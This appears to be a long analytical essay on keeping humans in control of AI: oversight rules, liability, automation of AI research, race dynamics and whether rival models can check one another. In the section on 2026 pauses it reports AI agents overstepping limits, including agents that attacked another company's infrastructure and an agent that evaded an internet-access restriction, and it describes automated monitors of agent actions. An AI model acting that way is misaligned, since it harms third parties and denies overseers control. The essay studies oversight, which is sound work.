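Similarly, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for finance, issued final guidance in October 2026 that asks institutions to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the level of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that institutions treat agents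 as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, as The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector* reports. This warning is a reason not to rely too heavily on Lee's comparison between supervising agents and managing staff.

The Financial Stability Board's recommendations reach many countries but do not bind any bank until a national regulator adopts them. Even then, two banks could set very different triggers for human review, and the bank with fewer triggers would have lower costs. A fixed rule would therefore do more to reduce the advantage of dropping review.

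### Weapons and nuclear launch

The January 2023 version of the US Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need. The directive's firmest requirement for a human decision is therefore about deployment. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

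States have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. These are political statements, and no inspections verify them.

Promises to require human approval for nuclear decisions are easier to keep than a promise to review every payment. Nuclear decisions are very rare, so requiring approval has few drawbacks in normal times, and no leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The greater danger is that approval becomes a formality. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still make the decision, but might have no way to check the warning.

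### Making the company pay for the harm

Liability is a second way to keep review, and it does not require a regulator to specify who checks what. It raises *L*, the loss the company itself bears, in the review condition. In the earlier example of a $5 review that prevents $25 of damage on average, the company will keep the review if it expects to bear at least a fifth of the damage.

Victims don't always sue or win. If the company expects to pay in only 15% of cases and loses nothing otherwise, the review is worth $3.75 to it, and it will drop the reviewer. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding about 6.7 times the damage in successful cases, but they rarely do this for ordinary carelessness. A start-up with $1 million in assets also can't pay for $100 million of damage, so the threat of a large judgment deters it less than it would a bank.

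The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from defective software will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it won't help someone whose loan application an AI agent wrongly rejects.

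Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors, but not necessarily to employ people to do it. Even if the company bears all the damage, an automated check as accurate as Anthropic's would cut the value of the $5 human review from $25 to $2.75. Negligence law could further weaken the case for human review once a better automated check becomes normal in an industry, because a company that relies on people alone may then look careless in court. While human review is still the norm, however, a company risks looking careless if it drops it.

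### When the reviewer takes the blame

In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software matched him to a photograph of a thief. Ben Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, cites the case as an example of blame shifting to the people around a system. Police leaders blamed the investigators' poor work rather than the software. The investigators had relied too much on the match, but this explanation leaves out the officials who chose the software and decided how investigators would use it.

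The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the invoice clerk approves a forged invoice because she has only four seconds for each payment. If the company disciplines her and leaves the pace unchanged, the next clerk will miss the next forgery. The company will also have a record of human approval to show an auditor.

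In most legal systems an employer must compensate outsiders for mistakes its staff make at work, so blaming the clerk doesn't usually save the company from paying. Blaming the clerk can still divert an investigation from the workload. A software supplier can shift more of the loss by requiring customers in its contract to review every output. When the agent makes a costly mistake, the supplier can then blame the customer for missing it, even if the supplier designed the screen that hid the danger.

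Blame can also make the clerk's judgement worse. She has to explain herself if she wrongly overrules the agent, but can say she followed the system if she wrongly agrees with it, so she has a reason to agree even when she has doubts. To counter this, a court or regulator could look at how many seconds the company allowed for each case and how many planted errors its reviewers caught, and hold the company responsible for the conditions it set.

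### Green's case against oversight mandates

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all share two flaws.

One problem with these policies is that people cannot provide the oversight they require. People defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often can't tell which are which. Time pressure makes this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

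The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight reassures the public and so makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that it should have rejected. A vendor can say that its tool merely advises, and the agency can say that officials make the final decision. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, this freedom protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

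Green's argument is strongest for predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the official may never learn whether the prediction was right. It is weaker when the reviewer can check the facts, as when a clerk phones a supplier to ask whether its bank account has changed. The argument also doesn't show that removing the reviewer would help, since the algorithm would still have the same flaws.

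A mandate could require proof that oversight works, and Green proposes something close to this. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and support its plan for human oversight with evidence. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways authorities might test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments.

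A checklist is enough to confirm that the clerk has a stop button and has completed her training, but measuring how often she catches forgeries requires many planted invoices. If she catches 30 of 50, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If she catches the same share of 400, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. But if only one invoice in 200 is fake, to keep the work realistic, the larger test requires 80,000 invoices, which would take about 6,700 hours to review at five minutes each. A large bank could spread this over many reviewers, while smaller companies might need to share tests.

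Requiring agencies to test whether human oversight works answers Green's first objection better than his second, because an agency could show that its staff catch most of an algorithm's errors and still be using the algorithm for a purpose it should not be used for.

### If the automated check is more accurate

Some oversight rules depend more than others on people being good at catching errors. The table shows what would probably happen to each duty if an automated check became more accurate than a human reviewer and the rule's wording stayed the same.

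| Rule | Effect on the human role |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person must still be able to override and stop the system, but may need to watch it less closely |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People keep the right to human intervention, with the same exceptions |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | A person must still corroborate a dismissal that relies primarily on software |
| SAFR and the FSB's guidance | Companies could send fewer actions to a person as the assessed risk falls |
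| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Commanders could treat less human involvement as "appropriate" |
| Nuclear commitments | A person still makes the decision |

Legislators can also change the wording of laws that require a human decision. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. If an AI system someday makes a serious error in 1% of diagnoses, and doctors who may overrule it raise that to 1.5%, the human decision would cause 500 additional serious errors per 100,000 diagnoses. Defenders of the law would then need a good reason other than accuracy.

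Accountability is one reason to require a human decision. A person can explain a decision under questioning and lose her job over it. The letter on bank oversight in The Business Times accepts that a human checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes. But the accountable person doesn't have to approve each action. It makes more sense to hold the finance director responsible for a payment agent than to hold a clerk responsible who had no say in how it works.

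The right to appeal requires more human decisions, though far fewer than if people approved every case. Suppose a bank's agent refuses 20,000 of 100,000 loan applications and 5% of those applicants appeal. People then decide 1,000 cases, or 1% of the total. A loan officer can consider circumstances missing from the data, such as an applicant whose income fell for a year while she cared for her father. The right protects only applicants who know they can appeal, so notice requirements like California's matter.

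Legitimacy is the reason for requiring a human decision that better machines affect least. Many people think a person should decide whether to send someone to prison, even if a machine would sentence more consistently. Green asks how far a decision calls for discretion, meaning judgement about circumstances that a general rule can't anticipate. Public opinion could change as people get used to machine decisions, but competition puts little pressure on this kind of rule, because a court that keeps human judges doesn't lose defendants to a faster court in the way a bank can lose borrowers to a faster bank.

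## Human control of AI development when laboratories compete

If a laboratory's researchers insist on directing every experiment, a competitor that lets its AI systems direct experiments may overtake it. Whether people stay involved in AI development depends on how much of the work still needs them and how much a laboratory loses by waiting for them.

### Who does each step of AI research

The loop starts when somebody chooses a research question, such as whether a model can learn more from the same data. Somebody then designs a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and judges the result. If the change looks good, somebody decides whether to use it in a full training run, and later whether to release the resulting model.

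OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company divides these steps between people and agents. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents do a growing share of the work in between. OpenAI used Epoch AI's scheme to sort its coding agents' output from January to August 2026 into six kinds of work. Code was the largest category in January. All six then grew, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

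This share is measured in tokens, so it doesn't rule out that agents influence plans. An agent that writes thousands of lines of code for an experiment can recommend dropping the whole project in one sentence.

At Anthropic, Claude writes about 80% of the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint. The two companies' accounts suggest roughly this division of labour:

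| Step | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Little, as far as the records show | Set priorities |
| Design the change | Help with ideas and specifications | Choose which ideas to pursue |
| Write the code | Most of it | Direct and review it |
| Run the experiment | Monitor runs and fix problems | Step in when an agent gets stuck |
| Judge the result | Help to analyse the data | Decide what is worth building on |
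| Train at full scale or release | Help to prepare the evidence | Make the decision |

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle more of these steps alone. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects linked to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The test covered only two projects, the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions their own way, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result fits the table, because the agents could build and run an experiment but did not satisfy the people who judged the research.

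### What the laboratories' measures count

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from an index that rates work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

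Suppose a researcher asks Claude for a program that removes duplicate pages from the training data. If she corrects its plan and tells it what to test next, they are working at AL3. If she comes back in the afternoon to a finished program, Claude has led the work. She was on the loop while Claude worked, but she may still be in the loop for the task as a whole if nobody can use the program until she accepts it. The index does not distinguish between these two roles.

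The index also measures a share of work, which can differ greatly from a share of decisions. One choice about what to train next may matter more than ninety-nine routine programs. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. It took its evidence from Slack messages and other internal records, so it could easily miss a decision that people made in person.

People now see very few of the individual actions that AI agents take. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. Another system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The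 researchers who use the agents also see some of their work, but the safety check on individual actions is almost entirely automatic.

OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure measures running time, not useful output. An agent that runs all night and achieves nothing adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving a problem.

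The better evidence for a continuing human role is that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents completed the rest, perhaps nearly half, without any intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and used an AI classifier to judge the others. The figure also doesn't measure how many failures a person could have prevented.

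Anthropic and OpenAI have mixed motives when they report such numbers, because a high figure appeals to investors and a statement that people remain in charge reassures regulators. Both companies could be honest and still choose the measures that suit them.

### What an outside check found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic's claims several times. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the judgement.

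METR then spent the 11 weeks to the end of October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this.

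METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the guess is very uncertain. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help, since 20% of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

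In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported a much larger effect, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, but both numbers could be right. If AI made 55% of the research 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the research as a whole would go about twice as fast. If only people could do that other 45%, even infinitely fast AI would make the whole only about 2.2 times as fast. The laboratory would then gain little more from better agents until it automated some of the remaining human work.

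METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it is not confident, and its view changed several times during the study. Staff said that AI mostly assists researchers at present. There were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the missing details could show rivals how to go faster.

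The measurements matter because companies tie their safety commitments to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in a comment in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She reads the November assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed. People still decide what to do after a threshold is crossed, but they cannot decide in time if the company notices months late.

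### A race in which caution costs the lead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects safety decisions in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

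A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, which is 0.8 for team A and 0.5 for team B, and their enmity is 1, so B gets nothing if A wins. If both chose full safety, A would win and there would be no disaster. But B would cut its safety to just under 0.7, because it would then win with an almost 70% chance of avoiding disaster. A would have to cut its own safety in response, and B would then cut again. They stop when A's safety has fallen to 0.3, because B could then win only by cutting its safety to zero, which would make disaster certain. A wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

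If the enmity is 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6. B now gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from A's victory, and to win it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would leave it worse off. In general, the leader's safety is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*),

where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. The leader can be fully cautious only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The model treats skill as partly a matter of luck. Each team's skill falls at random between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that differences in skill count for more against the advantage from cutting safety. For two teams that know each other's skill, the average chance of disaster is

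*e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²),

as long as *e* is no larger than μ. The table applies the same rules to larger groups. These are results of the model's assumptions, not estimates of the danger from real laboratories.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (μ) | Average chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 42% |
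| 10 | 1 | 2 | 82% |

More teams raise the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. With ten teams, the average gap between the top two is 1/11 of the range of skill, compared with 1/3 for two teams. This weakens the argument that having many suppliers keeps people in control. Ten suppliers give a customer a better chance of finding an agent that waits for approval, but they leave the leading developer less room to wait for its own safety tests.

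The danger is lower when skill matters more, because rivals usually can't close the leader's gap by cutting safety. For example, if one laboratory understands training far better than the others, they can't catch up just by skipping a few tests.

Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, both choose full safety if neither knows any team's skill, including its own, because a small cut in safety only slightly improves an uncertain chance of winning. If each team knows only its own skill, the average chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, it rises to 42%, because a team that learns it is just behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

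Knowing a rival's skill doesn't always increase the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, it lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because a team that learns it is well ahead can be careful. Without that knowledge, the team has to guard against a strong rival that might not exist.

### What the race model omits

The model has one race, one winner and one decision about safety. Real developers release models every few months, so they can change their plans after seeing what happened to a competitor that neglected safety. They also face customers, courts and employees who may leave. In the model only the winner's safety matters, but a real laboratory that comes second can still cause a disaster.

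In the model, safety work always slows a team down, but some safety work also improves the product. For example, a company that trains its agent to stay within the user's instructions has an agent that is both safer and easier to sell. When safety work has this effect, competition gives companies a reason to do it.

The model also has no warning signs before the finish and no enforceable agreements. If A and B could both commit to full safety, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to zero, and A would still win. But B would lose by keeping the agreement, so A would need a way to check that B was not cheating.

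Automated research is also missing. If the best model also does the best research, automation could increase the leader's advantage, and a larger lead would allow more caution. But the second laboratory's models speed up its research too, so the leader loses more ground during a fixed delay for safety testing. If rivals make progress at twice the old rate, they achieve in a two-week pause what used to take them four weeks.

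### Signs of a race in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy closely fits the model. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the equation above, the leader can likewise adopt full safety only when Δ is large.

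Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory mainly changes who leads. Consistent with that, it has called for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide that other parties can verify. But every laboratory can give the same reason for continuing, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how rivalry could weaken oversight without any change in written policy. Shorter development cycles leave less time for safety checks, and an ethics team may have no power to take a concern to someone who can stop a launch. The company still has reviewers, but they oversee development in name only. Frimpong's case study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies on company documents, public statements and reports of disputes, so it can illustrate this process but can't establish how much of it competition caused.

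Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if companies and governments continued as before. With pragmatic safety measures, they put the chance at 10% or less. These figures are only opinions, but the panel seems to have considered competition easier to moderate than dangerous capabilities, for which the chance stayed above 10% even with those measures.

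### Pauses that people did make

Several events in 2026 count against a simple version of the model. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face and compromised the company's research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

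Anthropic likewise paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training that let its most capable models use tools, after another of its agents had evaded a restriction on internet access. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

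People made all these decisions at the final step of the development loop, and some must have put their laboratories at a competitive disadvantage. The median leader on Epoch AI's capability index kept its place for only about seven weeks, so two weeks was a long time to lose. Despite the competition in 2026, some laboratories could evidently still stop.

But the pauses were only partial. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra models further because of their possible cyber capabilities. During the following week, the computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. By these figures, total computing power in the training runs that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have made the work safer, if Astra was the dangerous model, but it seems to have redirected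 research more than slowed it.

Shelving a release may also do little to slow the development loop, because the laboratory can still use the model to build the next one. In METR's findings at Anthropic, for example, the reported speed-up came from internal models that customers could not use. A full pause would require the laboratory to stop using the model in its own research.

Most of the pauses followed an incident or a failed test. The model doesn't include such warnings, so the pauses don't refute its account of what teams do before something goes wrong, but they show that visible failures can change a laboratory's incentives. A laboratory whose agents have just broken into another company has to consider its customers, regulators and staff, and a delay may harm it less than a second attack would.

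A better test would be whether a laboratory slows down when it is behind its competitors and has had no accident. The 2026 record contains no clear case of this.

### Pacing and outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing development across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

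The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Among the supporters, Amodei asked for government regulation, but Altman argued that companies could pace development safely by themselves, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured relying on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that models are safe.

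Anthropic did not slow down unilaterally. METR's assessment covered three unreleased models, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. The last run ended around or after the publication of Amodei's essay. This is what the race model predicts of a developer that would like everyone to slow down but expects to lose its position if it slows down first, though some critics called it contradictory. A company's support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of restraint until the company gives something up to slow down.

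Embedded evaluators could reduce the suspicion of cheating that ruins the agreement between teams A and B. If an evaluator inside B could confirm that B was keeping to full safety, A would have less reason to cut its own safety in advance. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees' access. This is more access than METR had for its November assessment, which Anthropic describes as separate from the new scheme.

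An evaluator can also reveal information that makes the race worse. If B learns that it is only slightly behind, it may cut safety to catch up, and if it learns how A became faster, it may close the gap. Evaluators could avoid some of this by reporting whether a laboratory kept its safety commitments but not how capable its next model is. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, as it largely has to trust METR now.

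Access alone gives an evaluator no authority to stop anything. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report, but it could not require the evidence to be published, and the company refused a small number of its requests for data. An evaluator without a veto is outside the development loop, even if she works in the company's offices. She can help the people inside it make better decisions, and she may cause the company trouble if it ignores her.

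### Rules that bind developers

The broadest agreement so far in the United States is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could find that a laboratory had ignored its own rule on who must approve a training run, but the accord does not give the auditor power to halt the run.

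California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also covers the risks of using a model inside the company, which is unusual. This matters for human control of AI development because a model can speed up research long before its release. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

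California's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use consumes more than $7,000 of AI computing a day at public prices, so $1 million would pay for that person's agents for about 143 days. A laboratory that expected a violation to keep it in the lead would hardly notice the fine, though it might fear the publicity or a lawsuit.

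The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Violations can bring fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties don't apply to a foreign laboratory that uses its best model only internally or sells it only outside the EU.

None of these laws requires a person to choose the research questions, approve an experiment or authorise the training of the next model. A developer could publish its risk assessment and report incidents on time while letting AI systems run the research. The law would give people outside the company more information about development without keeping anyone in the loop.

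A rule could instead require named people to authorise each large training run after seeing specified test results, and an outside evaluator to confirm that they had the results in time. Like the pauses in share trading, it would need to apply to every leading firm. Legislators would have to decide what counts as a large run, since a developer could split one into several smaller ones. They would also have to cover models that a developer uses only internally. A rule meant to slow development as a whole would also need to limit total computing power. Otherwise, a laboratory could move most of the restricted model's share of computing power to other models, as OpenAI did in August.

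## Whether rival models can check one another on people's behalf

An outside evaluator judging a laboratory's safety tests may lack the time or skill to do it alone. She could give the results to a competitor's model and ask it to look for faults. She would then only have to judge the faults it reports, which is often much easier than finding them. Rivalry pushes companies to check less, but it might also supply some of the checking this way, because a company gains when people discover a flaw in its competitor's model and so has a reason to offer a model that finds such flaws.

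The accounts office could have a second supplier's model review each payment before it goes out, or have five rival models vote on it. Two models could also argue over a doubtful invoice in front of the clerk, who then decides. These checks fail if the checking models miss the same forgeries as the agent, or detect a forgery and don't report it.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose each checker misses 10% of forged invoices, and a payment stops if any checker objects. If the checkers miss forgeries independently, three of them miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But if each later checker misses 60% of the forgeries that got past the earlier ones, the three miss 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

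These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table also assumes that each checker wrongly stops 1% of genuine payments, independently of the others.

| Checkers | Forgeries missed if independent | Forgeries missed with the 60% overlap | Genuine payments stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 0.1% | 9.6% |

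With the overlap, it takes ten checkers to do as well as three independent ones. Ten checkers also stop about 960 of every 10,000 genuine payments. The clerk has to sort these out, so her approval fatigue returns. A majority vote of three stops far fewer genuine payments (about 0.03%), but it lets a forgery through whenever at least two of the three miss it, which happens to 2.8% of forgeries even with independent checkers.

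### How similar the models' mistakes are

Correlated errors are mistakes that different models tend to make on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

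A person who relies on two models is worse off when both give the same wrong answer than when they give different wrong answers, because she can at least notice a disagreement and look into it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

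where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

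Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. The study doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but it suggests that a judge from another company can still be biased.

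In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the models always err together.

If two judges each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, both err on the same case with probability

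*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If each judge has an error rate of *p* = 0.08 and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.56, both err on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge errs on about 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong, the same overlap as in the invoice example.

Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Their three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.56). Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. This measure describes how much independent evidence the judges provide, but doesn't predict how accurate their vote will be.

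Some of the overlap in models' errors may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models are all marked wrong for giving the right answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same answer, which could mean a shared blind spot or a mistake in the key.

Wrong reference answers can make judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose two judges each err independently on 4% of cases, and 4% of the reference answers are wrong. Each judge then appears to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing some reference answers at random hardly affected the correlation, but they tried this with the weaker judges, which were right only 63% of the time. A few wrong references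 matter much less when judges make that many errors.

Forecasting avoids this problem because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions. The models therefore do seem to share errors, even if tests with answer keys exaggerate how much.

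### Choosing checkers by their mistakes

A model's supplier is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent of another model's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the researchers expected an auditor from another model family to share fewer errors with the original judge, but it did not. Among six arrangements, the one whose errors differed most from the judge's improved accuracy by 10 percentage points when it replaced that judge, while the one whose errors were most similar improved it by three.

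A company could instead plant forged invoices and record which ones each model misses. Suppose checkers A and B, both leading models, each miss 10% of the forgeries, and B misses 60% of the ones A missed. Checker C, a weaker model, misses 20% overall but only 30% of the ones A missed. A and B together miss 6% of the forgeries, while A and C together miss 3%, so C is the better partner for A even though it is weaker than B. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that choosing the most accurate models for a panel is best only if their errors are independent.

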